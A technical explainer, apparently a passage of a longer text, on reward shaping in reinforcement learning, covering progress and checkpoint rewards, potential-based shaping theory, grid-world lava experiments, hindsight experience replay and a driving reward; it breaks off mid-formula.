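Suppose the robot is at the closed end of an alcove, with the goal four cells away on the other side of the wall. To get there, it has to back out ten cells, move three cells sideways, go forward fourteen and move three cells back across. The whole detour takes 30 steps. If the progress reward is 1 per cell, the choice of distance measure determines what the robot earns on the way:

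| Progress reward | Backing out (10 steps) | Going around (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, with an equal loss for retreating | −10 | +14 |
| Straight-line distance, with no loss for retreating | 0 | +14.3 |
| Straight-line distance, only for a new closest point | 0 | +4 |
| Length of the shortest open route | +10 | +20 |

With the first rule, the robot loses 11 points, including step penalties, before it gains any. Standing still for those ten steps would lose it only 1. Without discounting, the detour is still worth taking because its total return is 10 − 3 + 4 = +11. But the robot has to complete most of the detour before the learning algorithm gets any evidence of that.

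Discounting can make staying in the dead end the better choice even for a robot that knows the way out. At γ = 0.95, with no time limit, the detour returns about −2.4 and standing still forever returns −2, because the losses for retreating come first and the later gains are discounted more. Without the progress reward, the detour would return about +0.7 and leaving would be the better choice.

Leaving retreats unpenalized doesn't solve the problem, because the robot can again earn points by rocking back and forth. Under the second rule, a robot in the alcove can earn 80 points by doing this for 200 steps, compared with 21.3 for going around to the goal.

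Measuring distance along the shortest open route removes the conflict, since every step of the detour then counts as progress. The designer needs a map or a planner to find that route, which is usually easy in simulation because the simulator already stores the positions of the walls. The trained robot doesn't necessarily need the map, since only the reward calculation uses it. But a route calculated from an outdated map can be just as misleading as a straight line. If someone has locked a door on that route, the reward will keep drawing the robot to it.

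Straight-line distance is even less reliable in buildings with several floors. If the goal is 3 metres directly overhead and the stairs are 20 metres away, walking to the stairs increases the straight-line distance from 3 to just over 20 metres. *GLST*, which trains a four-legged robot on terrain that includes multi-level stairs, adds a separate reward for reducing the vertical distance to the goal. This helps once the robot is climbing, but gives no guidance on the flat stretch before the stairs.

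### Which rules stop the circling?

The simplest fix is to reward a checkpoint only once. The robot can then earn at most 2 from it, and the intended route earns +9, more than any amount of circling. But the agent has to be able to tell whether it has already collected the bonus. If its inputs contain only its position, it can't distinguish the first pass, which gives 2, from the fourth, which gives nothing. An agent that passes four times in an episode would learn that a pass gives 0.5 on average, and might keep going back. Klassen describes a grid in which the agent must pick up numbered flags, and the agent's state includes the flags collected so far.

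Even a one-time checkpoint can lead the agent off course. A reward of +2 makes a detour of up to 20 steps worthwhile, whether or not visiting the checkpoint helps with the task. With several checkpoints, the agent may also collect them in whatever order is most convenient, which could mean driving part of the route backwards.

Requiring a fixed order prevents that. It would also have stopped the boat from scoring repeatedly in the lagoon, since after its first three targets it would have had to move on to the fourth. But with a fixed order, an agent that misses a checkpoint can't collect any later rewards until it goes back. Suppose the robot drives just past the second of five checkpoints, and turning back would take 20 extra steps. It would lose 2 points in step penalties but could then collect the remaining four checkpoints, worth 8 points, so the robot should turn around. Turning around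 is harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous on a road. The designer can make the checkpoints wide enough that a robot on any sensible route will pass through them, or let a later checkpoint count even if the agent missed an earlier one.

Another option is to take the bonus back when the agent crosses a checkpoint in the wrong direction. This works if the checkpoint spans the whole corridor. If it is a gate in an open room, the agent can drive through it forwards, return around the outside and drive through again without crossing it backwards.

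For progress rewards, the corresponding rule is an equal loss for moving away. In Klassen's row of positions, a backward move then costs 4 instead of 1, and a round trip loses 2, exactly as it did before the bonus existed. In general, the gains and losses cancel for every stretch the agent covers twice. Without discounting, only the first and last distances remain:

$$w(d_0 - d_1) + w(d_1 - d_2) + \dots + w(d_{T-1} - d_T) = w(d_0 - d_T)$$

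Without discounting, circling therefore earns no net progress reward, however long it lasts. Discounting leaves a small remainder, because a gain now counts for slightly more than an equal loss one step later, but the total progress reward can never exceed w times the starting distance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a slightly adjusted form of this reward adds no incentive to circle and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

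The plain difference still has the dead-end problem. Like most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues checked, it also lets the agent keep its progress reward after a crash. A robot that earns 1 per cell and has a fatal collision one cell short of the goal still gets a return of 29 − 2.9 − 1 = +25.1.

*GLST* avoids the loss for retreating by paying only when the robot gets closer to the current goal than ever before:

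$$r_t = w\,\max(d_{\min} - d_t,\ 0)$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the closest distance so far, and it resets with each new goal. The robot earns nothing for covering the same ground twice, and the total again can't exceed w times the starting distance. But the rule gives no guidance while the robot takes a detour. In the alcove example, the robot earns nothing for progress until step 25 of 30, so its reward is sparse when it most needs help. The reward also depends on the past, so the agent needs some memory of how close it has already been.

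To discourage the robot from stalling, *GLST* adds a penalty for staying near places it has already visited on the way to the current goal. The penalty grows with the number of earlier positions nearby, up to a cap. This should push the robot out of a dead end, because standing still keeps adding positions in one spot, whereas backing out takes the robot through places it has mostly visited only once. *GLST* also notes that the penalty pushes the robot away from the best route when that route crosses ground it has already covered. It therefore keeps a separate record of visited places for each goal, so the robot can freely reuse a corridor it explored while looking for the previous goal. The penalty still applies when the robot retraces its steps while looking for the same goal.

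The complete system still had trouble with dead ends and poor routes, even though it also has a memory designed to help with them. In simulated runs with a chain of five goals, each 4 to 15 metres away along the path, the robot reached all five in 79.2% of runs and ran out of time in 10.1%. When the paths were up to 20 metres long, it succeeded in 64.6% and ran out of time in 20.4%. *GLST* attributes the timeouts mainly to poor routes chosen with only a partial view of the surroundings.

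Designers of racing agents can usually avoid these detours by measuring progress along the centre line of the track, as Fuchs and colleagues did in Gran Turismo. The centre line follows every bend, so it never leads into a wall. If driving backwards reduces the total reward, an agent gains nothing by circling on one stretch but still earns the full reward for each lap it completes, as it should in a race.

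The car can still collect the reward without following the centre line. On a bend where the centre line has a radius of 50 metres, a car driving 5 metres inside it covers 45 metres for every 50 metres of credited progress. That is good racing if the car stays on the track. At a hairpin, where two stretches of road run side by side, the nearest point on the centre line can jump from one stretch to the other. If 400 metres of track separate those two points, a car that cuts across 30 metres of grass gets credit for all 400. The designer has to stop the car from leaving the track or limit how much progress it can earn in one step. Centre-line progress also requires a known route, so it suits a race track or a planned delivery better than a search through an unfamiliar building.

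## Which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged, and does that protect learning?

A progress reward that takes back as much for retreating as it gives for advancing is almost safe. With a small correction for discounting, it belongs to a family of shaping rewards that can't change the best policy in any environment. Ng, Harada and Russell identified this family in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, as a rough estimate of how promising that state is. On each step from a state s to the next state s′, the agent receives

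$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the task reward. For the robot, Φ could be minus the number of cells left to the goal. At γ = 0.99, moving from 20 cells away to 19 then adds 20 − 0.99 × 19 = 1.19, and moving back adds 19 − 0.99 × 20 = −0.80.

### Why the total doesn't depend on the route

Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

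The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After N steps, only γ^N Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. If the last state has zero potential, the total is −Φ(first state), whatever the agent did along the way. The same holds in a discounted task that never ends, because γ^N approaches zero.

The agent can't choose where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, and the differences in return between policies don't change.

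Klassen goes through a proof that works one step at a time. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

where R is the task reward for the step. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\bigl(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\right]$$

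This is the same equation for a task with the shaped reward, and Q\* − Φ solves it. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, unless the designer knows something about the environment, any change other than potential-based shaping or multiplying the whole reward by a positive number may make a worse policy optimal. Some other bonuses are harmless in particular environments. A one-time +2 at a doorway does no harm if every route to the goal goes through that doorway, but the designer has to know the building to be sure, because in another building the same +2 could make a detour worthwhile. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point by writing the search for the best policy as a linear programme. For fixed transition probabilities,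 other harmless shaping rewards exist, such as one with the same expected value for every action in every state of an endless task. These are safe only for those probabilities, whereas potential-based shaping is safe for any.

### Why the potential has to be zero at the end

After the cancellation, the only remaining term the agent can influence is the potential of the state where the episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. The first gives no task reward, but the designer has assigned it a potential of 1000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the agent receives 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1.

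Setting the potential Φ to zero at every terminal state leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent that has gained potential then loses all of it on its last step, and an agent that has lost potential regains it. Grześ had earlier proposed making the shaping reward zero on the final move, but this doesn't work because the same gap in potential could occur one step before the end.

Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a timeout. That is right if the learning algorithm counts no reward after the timeout. If the algorithm instead bootstraps from the last state, its estimate of that state's value already has Φ subtracted from it, as the proof above shows. The designer should then keep the usual potential there so that the two Φ terms cancel. Setting the potential to zero while bootstrapping leaves an error of γΦ in the last update.

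### Shaping as a first guess

Many algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, estimates of the return from each action in each state, and update them after every step. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compares two such learners. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives only the task reward, but its initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s.

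Given the same experiences, both learners make the same correction at every step. The shaped learner's correction includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because the reward contains it. The other learner's correction includes the same amount because its initial estimates are higher by Φ(s′) for the next state and by Φ(s) for the current state. Within any one state, the two learners' estimates differ by the same amount for every action, so both rank the actions alike. Nearly all common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between Q-values, and under those rules the two learners behave identically.

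Potential-based shaping acts like a set of initial value estimates that experience gradually overwrites, so a bad potential does no lasting harm given enough training, but it can be very slow to correct. Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are too low, the number of steps a learner needs to first reach a goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. If the estimates are too high and the world has no randomness, the number grows only polynomially, because each action the learner tries turns out worse than expected and it moves on to the others.

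The equivalence is exact when the agent stores its values in a table. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it fails if the designer changes the potential during training, although the best policy remains unchanged.

### The three signals as potentials

The checkpoint reward can be written as potential-based shaping. Let the potential Φ be 2 on the goal's side of the checkpoint doorway, and 0 on the other side and at the goal itself, with γ = 1 for simplicity. The robot gains 2 when it goes through the doorway and loses 2 when it goes back or reaches the goal. The intended route returns 10 − 3 + 2 − 2 = +7, the same as without a checkpoint. Circling through the doorway adds no net shaping reward, and a 20-step detour to collect the bonus no longer increases the return.

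The bonus is now effectively a loan, but it still helps, because the learning algorithm sees a reward at the doorway long before the robot first finds the goal. If the checkpoint is a gate in an open room, the potential can depend on whether the robot has passed the gate instead of where it is standing, as long as the robot's state includes that record. For Klassen's grid of numbered flags, with four flags to collect before the goal, the potential is

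$$\Phi = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 30, each flag raises the potential by 6.

A step penalty almost fits the form too. Give every non-terminal state the same potential C. Each ordinary step then adds γC − C, a loss of (1 − γ)C, and the last step adds 0 − C. The discounted total is always −C, however long the episode is:

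$$-(1-\gamma)C\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{N-2}) - \gamma^{N-1}C = -C$$

For the robot at γ = 0.99, C = 10 gives the familiar penalty of 0.1 per step, followed by a penalty of 10 on the last step. The ordinary step penalty takes only 0.1 on the last step, so ending the episode gives the robot 9.9 more reward than under the potential-based version, and discounting makes that difference worth more the sooner the episode ends. This just makes the robot hurry if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. But if a crash also ends it, with a penalty of 1, the difference is nearly ten times that penalty, which creates the incentive to crash early. Without discounting, a constant potential produces no per-step penalty, so no step penalty is potential-based at γ = 1.

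By Wiewiora's result, the harmless version with C = 10 is the same as raising all the robot's initial estimates by 10, which encourages it to try actions it hasn't tried. A designer who wants a step penalty only to encourage this, and doesn't care how long the trip takes, could raise the initial estimates instead.

A collision penalty should not be potential-based if the designer wants it to change the robot's final behavior. Suppose Φ is −1 while the robot touches a wall and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, the robot loses 0.99 on making contact, gains 0.01 for every further step of scraping and gains 1 on leaving the wall. The discounted total is zero, so there is no net penalty for scraping. If contact ends the episode, there isn't even an initial penalty, because the crash is a terminal state and its potential is zero. Hao's penalty for being close to a pillar would have the same problem. As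 a potential, it would penalize the arm for approaching and cancel that penalty when the arm moved away, so the best path would again almost touch the surface. Penalties like these belong in the task reward, at a size the designer can justify.

Some bonuses, such as a point for touching the ball, depend on the agent's action as well as its state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes several attempts to handle such bonuses. Potentials can depend on time without changing the optimal policy. They can also depend on the action, but the designer then has to remove their effect from the learned Q-values, because they no longer shift the values of all actions in a state equally. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward into a potential-based one, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy.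 Behboudian's group suggested shrinking the shaping reward to zero during training, so that the agent finishes on the task reward alone.

### When the safe form pays for a crash

A constant added to Φ makes no difference to which policy is best, but it can completely change the rewards that the agent sees on the way. Take the robot 30 cells from its goal, with γ = 1 and fatal collisions, and compare two potentials that differ only by 30:

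| Outcome | No shaping | Φ = −distance | Φ = 30 − distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash immediately | −1 | +29 | −1 |
| Crash after 29 steps | −3.9 | +26.1 | −3.9 |
| Reach the goal in 30 steps | +7 | +37 | +7 |

The gaps between the rows are the same in every column. But with Φ = −distance, a robot that crashes immediately gets all 30 points of "progress" in one step, because the crash is a terminal state and the potential jumps from −30 to 0. With Φ = 30 − distance, both crashing and reaching the goal take back whatever the robot has gained, so the last step into the goal gives a reward of 10 − 29 = −19 before the step penalty. An experienced learner can correct for either effect, but one that has seen only a few outcomes might be misled.

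In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured what this does to learning by training agents on two small MiniGrid tasks. In each, the agent starts in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and has to reach the opposite corner through the only opening in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells, though the reward calculation uses the full map. Reaching the goal gives a reward of between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, and an episode times out after 324 steps.

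Only the reward differed between conditions. One group received just the sparse task reward. Two groups received exact potential-based shaping, where Φ was minus the distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, so it rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One of these groups used straight-line distance and the other used the length of the shortest open path. A fourth group received a forward-only bonus, which rewarded straight-line progress but did not penalize retreating. Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran each combination ten times, for a total of 160 runs, and registered their main comparisons in advance.

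The cancellation holds for every path, so the guarantee also covers agents that see only part of the map. The only exception is when an episode ends at the time limit. The final potential then does not cancel, but after 324 steps discounting shrinks it to about 4% of its size.

The results for the lava task were:

| View | Reward | Average success during training | Final success | Early deaths in lava | Runs that never learned |
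|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | Sparse | 0.56 | 76% | 22.5% | 1 of 10 |
| 7 × 7 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 61% | 53.3% | 3 of 10 |
| 7 × 7 | Straight-line potential, lowered next to lava | 0.47 | 64% | 56.3% | 1 of 10 |
| 7 × 7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 93% | 28.9% | 0 of 10 |
| 7 × 7 | Forward-only bonus | 0.00 | 0% | 7.7% | 10 of 10 |
| 5 × 5 | Sparse | 0.44 | 71% | 18.7% | 2 of 10 |
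| 5 × 5 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 71% | 58.2% | 1 of 10 |
| 5 × 5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.79 | 89% | 43.0% | 0 of 10 |

Early deaths are the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps.

### Which distance helped

The shortest-path potential sped up learning compared with the sparse reward. The evidence was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499, after correcting for the number of comparisons) and stronger with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to learning speed in the lava task with either view.

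The likely reason is that the sparse agents had an exploration problem. In the first 50,000 steps, 61% of their episodes ended in death, but they soon learned to avoid the lava and ran out of time instead. In 88% of those timeouts, the agent hadn't crossed the line because it hadn't found the opening. The shortest-path potential rises all the way along the route through the opening, whereas the straight-line potential rises towards the goal even where lava is in the way. With the larger view, agents trained with the straight-line potential timed out before crossing in 23% of evaluation episodes, compared with 6% for the shortest-path potential.

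Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a drone experiment by Zhang and colleagues with a similar result. When the drone flew through obstacles at 9 m/s, its success rate was 0% with straight-line distance and about 44% with shortest-path distance. That experiment didn't use the exact potential-based form, so the grid results are a cleaner test of the distance measure, though on a much easier task.

A potential can improve little when the agent already explores easily. With a wall instead of lava and the larger view, agents trained on the sparse reward averaged 0.89, and those trained with the two potentials scored 0.90 and 0.88. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning, even though it provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Agents trained with it scored 0.82, compared with 0.94 for the sparse reward (p = 0.002).

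### Why stepping into lava earned a bonus

Both potentials are negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where they are 0. An agent halfway along has a potential of about −0.5. If it steps into lava, the episode ends, its potential rises to 0, and it receives a shaping reward of about +0.5. The best step towards the goal earns only about +0.12 under the straight-line potential.

Dying is still never the best policy. An agent that reaches the goal collects the same discounted total of +1 in shaping rewards as one that dies, plus the task reward. But it collects that +1 in small amounts over many correct steps, while an agent that walks into lava gets whatever remains of it at once. An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so it has little experience from which to learn that doing so gives more reward than walking into lava.

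Both potentials give this bonus, but deaths rose much more with the straight-line one. The straight-line potential probably also draws agents to the edge of the lava, because moving straight at the goal keeps earning reward until only lava is left in front of them. The shortest-path potential leads agents towards the opening, and because those agents learned sooner, more of their episodes within the first 500,000 steps were successful. Khabibullaev and Dandekar didn't register the comparison of death rates in advance, but they had predicted the increase from the arithmetic, and the difference between the straight-line and sparse agents is large with both views.

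These deaths only waste time in a simulator, but on a real robot each one could wreck the machine, and the theorem puts no limit on how many happen before the policy improves.

Lowering the potential by about 0.12 in the cells next to lava did not help keep the agent away from it. The terminal potential has to be zero, so the change can't penalize the step into lava and instead increases the shaping reward for it. For example, lowering a cell's Φ from −0.5 to −0.62 raises the shaping reward for stepping from that cell into lava from +0.5 to +0.62. The change also penalizes approaching the opening, which lies in the same line as the lava and is the only way through.

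### Loops with and without the guarantee

None of the 20 runs with the forward-only bonus learned either task, and the trained agents went in loops in nearly every episode. In the lava task they had the lowest rate of early death, 7.7% of episodes, because an agent rocking back and forth in open space doesn't go near lava. Each round trip between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and repeating it earns up to about 2.0 after discounting. Going straight to the goal earns less than 2, because discounting reduces both the 1 for progress and the reward of at most 1 for arriving.

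It is harder to explain why some agents looped with the shortest-path potential. On the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with this potential never learned, while the other seven finished with success rates of at least 94%. All ten learned with the larger view, and all ten sparse-reward runs learned with the smaller view.

One possible cause of the failed runs was a side effect of negative potentials. An agent that stands still at potential Φ receives γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ, which is +0.01 per step at the starting potential of −1. With discounting, these rewards exactly offset the loss from collecting the rest of the progress reward later, so they give the agent no reason to wait. But in the failed runs, the undiscounted total was higher for episodes that timed out (about 2.5 to 2.8 points) than for those that reached the goal (about 2.1). The training code also rescaled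 rewards during training, and PPO, the learning algorithm, relies partly on sums over a short stretch of steps, so it may not have weighted the two outcomes as in the theorem.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by raising the potential by 1 everywhere except at terminal states, which turns the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the trained agents looped about as often as before, so the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation. They suggest two other possible causes but tested neither. With shaping, the agent's second network, which estimates future reward, has to estimate a quantity that depends on the agent's position on the full map, and a 5 × 5 view often doesn't reveal that position. The rescaling of rewards could also be the cause. The experiments used ten runs per condition, one set of training settings and two small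 grids, so the three failures show that the problem exists but not how common it would be elsewhere.

### Choosing a potential that speeds up learning

There is less theory about how shaping affects learning speed than about when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, point out that designers rely heavily on shaping although little formal work explains how much data it saves. They add shaped rewards to a method that explores by seeking out unfamiliar states, and prove that particular choices of shaping reduce how much experience the agent needs without making its eventual performance worse. They do not show that every potential will help.

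Müller and Kudenko show that a good potential can easily fail if the agent's initial Q-values don't suit it. In theory, the ideal potential for a state is the best return available from there. Every optimal action then earns a shaped reward of exactly 0, and every mistake earns less. They gave this potential to agents in an empty 25 × 25 grid. Agents whose Q-values all started at 0 learned quickly, but agents whose values started at 1 or −1 still hadn't learned after 100,000 steps. When the values start at 1, even a correct action gives the agent less than it expected, so it has to try everything. When they start at −1, a mistake can give the agent more than it expected, so it repeats the mistake.

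Their remedy is to shift the potential instead of the initial estimates, which are hard to control in a neural network. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state raises the reward on every step by b, except the last. The right b cancels the mismatch between the ordinary reward and the initial Q-values:

$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}} - r_{\text{step}}$$

where r_step is the task reward on an ordinary step. In a grid with a reward only at the goal, agents with the matching shift reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps and agents with any other shift that they tried didn't.

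The same shift caused problems when the task had a penalty of 1 per step. At γ = 0.95 and with initial estimates of zero, the matching shift lowers the potential by 20, so ending an episode in any way gives a bonus of roughly 20 points. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero at timeouts, and some agents kept returning to whichever cell they had been in when an earlier episode timed out. In each run, the agent either learned very quickly or failed to learn in the time available. The lava agents could get a smaller bonus of the same kind.

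With neural networks, the effect of the shift differed between two standard tests. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses 1 per step. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential and got the most reliable results with b = 1, the value that cancels the step penalty. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step, shaping sped up learning for every shift of zero or below and ruined it for every shift above zero.

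Discounting creates another problem that no shift fully removes. Suppose Φ is the number of cells the robot has covered, and γ = 0.99. Moving forward one cell earns a shaping reward of 0.99(Φ + 1) − Φ, which is positive at first, zero after 99 cells and negative from then on. On a long route, the robot would get a small penalty for each correct step past that point, even though the total still cancels. Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially, so that each improvement raises the potential enough to keep the shaping reward positive.

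In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged robot to run at commanded speeds. Learning was unstable when the shaping term included the discount factor γ, so they left it out. This gives up the strict guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but the departure from the exact form is small. Their term, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), equals the exact form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). At their discount factor of 0.99, the extra reward on each step is one hundredth of Φ(s′).

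Jeon and colleagues compared ordinary shaping rewards with potential-based ones. Both versions rewarded the robot for keeping its torso upright, its body about 60 centimetres off the ground, and its legs symmetrical. In ten runs of each, the potential-based version learned only slightly faster. Its main advantage was that the weights on these rewards mattered much less. Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With large weights, the robots trained on ordinary rewards held their posture at the expense of running, especially when the reward was for staying upright, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The robots trained on potential-based rewards did about equally well across most of the range. They also ran with their bodies about 64 centimetres off the ground on average, while the others stayed almost exactly at the 60-centimetre target.

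Robots trained without shaping rewards often ran with their legs turned inward and fell in fast turns. Potential-based shaping also corrected this. Since it barely changes which policy is best, the robots trained without shaping had probably learned a poor gait, and shaping helped them find a better one.

These hints came from people who knew something about running. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) avoid designing a potential by using the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a scale η. The potential changes with every update, but they prove that learning with a table still converges, and to the same ranking of actions as without shaping, if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005.

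Their tests on 40 Atari games used scales from 0.5 to 10, far outside that range, so the proof doesn't cover the settings that worked. A scale of about 2 gave the best overall score. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the method helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. Adamczyk and colleagues also compared shaped and unshaped training game by game, using the best of six scales for each game, with five runs per scale. Picking the best of six noisy averages would make shaping look somewhat helpful even if it had no effect.

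## Do sparse or simpler rewards work better?

A designer can avoid the distortions of shaping rewards by rewarding only the outcome. A robot then can't collect progress rewards by moving in circles, and the designer has no progress or checkpoint weights to tune.

An agent trained on a sparse reward can even score higher on the dense reward than an agent trained on the dense reward. Vasan and colleagues scored their simulated arms with the dense reward, which penalizes distance from the target and adds 1 for each step spent on it. On the harder version of the task, arms trained with only a constant step penalty scored higher than arms trained on the dense reward. The step penalty works like a sparse reward because an attempt's total depends only on how long the episode lasts. But those arms had to come almost to a stop on the target to end the episode, which may have taught them to hold still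 there, so sparseness may not explain the whole difference.

The main drawback of sparse rewards is that the agent may never find the rewarded outcome. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of possible transitions between states that give more than the usual reward, and argues that a low density doesn't by itself make a task hard. The robot with ten potentially fatal choices has 20 possible transitions (one safe and one fatal at each choice), and one of them gives the higher reward. The robot in the long corridor has a lower reward density, with one such transition out of at least 90, yet it reaches its goal by chance far more often.

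A sparse reward can also be wrong. Hao's robot arm could pass through a pillar and still reach its goal, so with a reward for arrival alone, it would have earned the full reward despite the collision. A designer who leaves out the collision penalty is still choosing its size, by setting it to zero.

Learning can be noisy even when the reward is for the right outcome. *AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains robots on chains of subtasks. If a robot completes four subtasks and fails the fifth, it earns nothing, and the algorithm makes the successful early actions less likely too. If the algorithm had estimated an 80% chance of success before the fifth subtask, the failure is 0.8 worse than expected, and at common settings PPO passes about 54% of that shortfall back to an action ten steps earlier. If the estimate was right, four successes, each 0.2 better than expected, offset each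 failure in the long run, but a robot with few attempts may unlearn useful actions first.

Zhang and colleagues assign less of the shortfall to subtasks that the robot had already completed. On ten long simulated tasks, their full method raised the success rate from 95.4% to 99.0% with one robot model and from 94.8% to 98.8% with another. The method also makes the robot practise its weakest subtasks more often, so the change in credit doesn't account for all of the gain. Assigning less blame to completed subtasks could also make the robot less likely to unlearn early actions that cause later failures, such as putting a cup down where it can't grasp it later.

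### Turning a failed attempt into a successful one

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found a way to learn from failed attempts without a shaping reward. Suppose a robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall. It has failed to reach the kitchen, but it has recorded a way to reach the hall. Their method works as follows:

1. The policy receives the goal (the kitchen) as an input, and the robot makes its attempt.
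2. The algorithm stores every step with that goal. Each step has a reward of −1, because the robot never arrived.
3. The algorithm stores a second copy of the steps, with the hall as the goal, and recalculates the rewards. The last step now gets 0, because the robot arrived.
4. The algorithm trains the policy on a random mixture of both copies.

The second copy is valid because the goal affects which moves the robot chooses, but not the effects of those moves. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy wouldn't have chosen. The robot first learns to reach places it reaches by chance, then gradually learns to reach more difficult ones.

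Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried hindsight replay on a row of bits. The agent flips one bit per step and loses 1 point per step until the row matches a random target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an untrained agent practically never succeeds. A standard algorithm solved the task with up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with hindsight replay solved it with up to 50.

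They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The standard algorithm solved none of these tasks, while hindsight replay solved all three almost perfectly. The best version relabelled each step with four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same episode. On a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining with random errors of about a centimetre added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

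The method depends on the attempts reaching varied places. If the arm never touches the box, the relabelled goal is where the box already was, and the arm learns nothing about pushing. In navigation, the designer would also have to keep the collision penalty in the relabelled copy. Otherwise, when a robot drives into a wall, the attempt counts as a success at reaching that spot, with no penalty for the collision.

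### Why did shaped rewards fail on the same tasks?

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the success signal with shaped rewards. Some penalized the object's distance from its target, and others rewarded reducing that distance. Agents trained with these rewards didn't solve any of the three tasks, with or without hindsight replay. Rescaling the distances didn't help, and neither did a reward for moving the gripper towards the object.

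They suggest two reasons. One is that a shaped reward can differ a lot from the condition for success, which here was pushing the box to within 7 centimetres of the target. If the arm earns a point for each centimetre closer it moves the box, moving it from 30 centimetres away to 8 earns 22 points and fails, while moving it to 6 earns 24 and succeeds. The other reason is that the arm loses reward when it pushes the box the wrong way, as a clumsy arm often will. In some runs, it learned not to touch the box at all.

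The experiment shows that a plausible distance reward can be harder to learn from than a sparse one when the algorithm can use failed attempts. It isn't strong evidence against adding a shaping reward to a task reward, because the distance rewards replaced the success signal. A potential-based addition would have kept the full difference between success and failure.

*ARCHER* (2018) found that the relabelling in hindsight replay biases what the agent learns, and counters this by giving larger rewards in the relabelled copy than in the original. Vasan and colleagues note that hindsight replay is harder to apply when the robot learns from camera images. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) trains an agent to reach one difficult goal using contrastive learning, which needs no reward and instead learns which states tend to follow which actions. This agent outperformed a standard algorithm given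 sparse rewards, dense rewards, or sparse rewards with hindsight replay.

### A driving reward with one source of points

Hindsight replay suits tasks where the agent could aim for many different goals. Driving in traffic also requires the agent to follow rules on the way. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for driving in the CARLA simulator. The older one, from a popular driving system called Roach, added up separate rewards for matching a desired speed, position and direction, which hand-written rules calculated at every step.

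At a red light, the desired speed was zero, so a stationary car earned the full speed reward with no risk of crashing. Lights in CARLA are red for much longer than they are green. Some cars therefore learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. Many of them later stopped doing this, but they still slowed down when approaching a green light.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a single source of reward:

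$$r_t = \text{RC}_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

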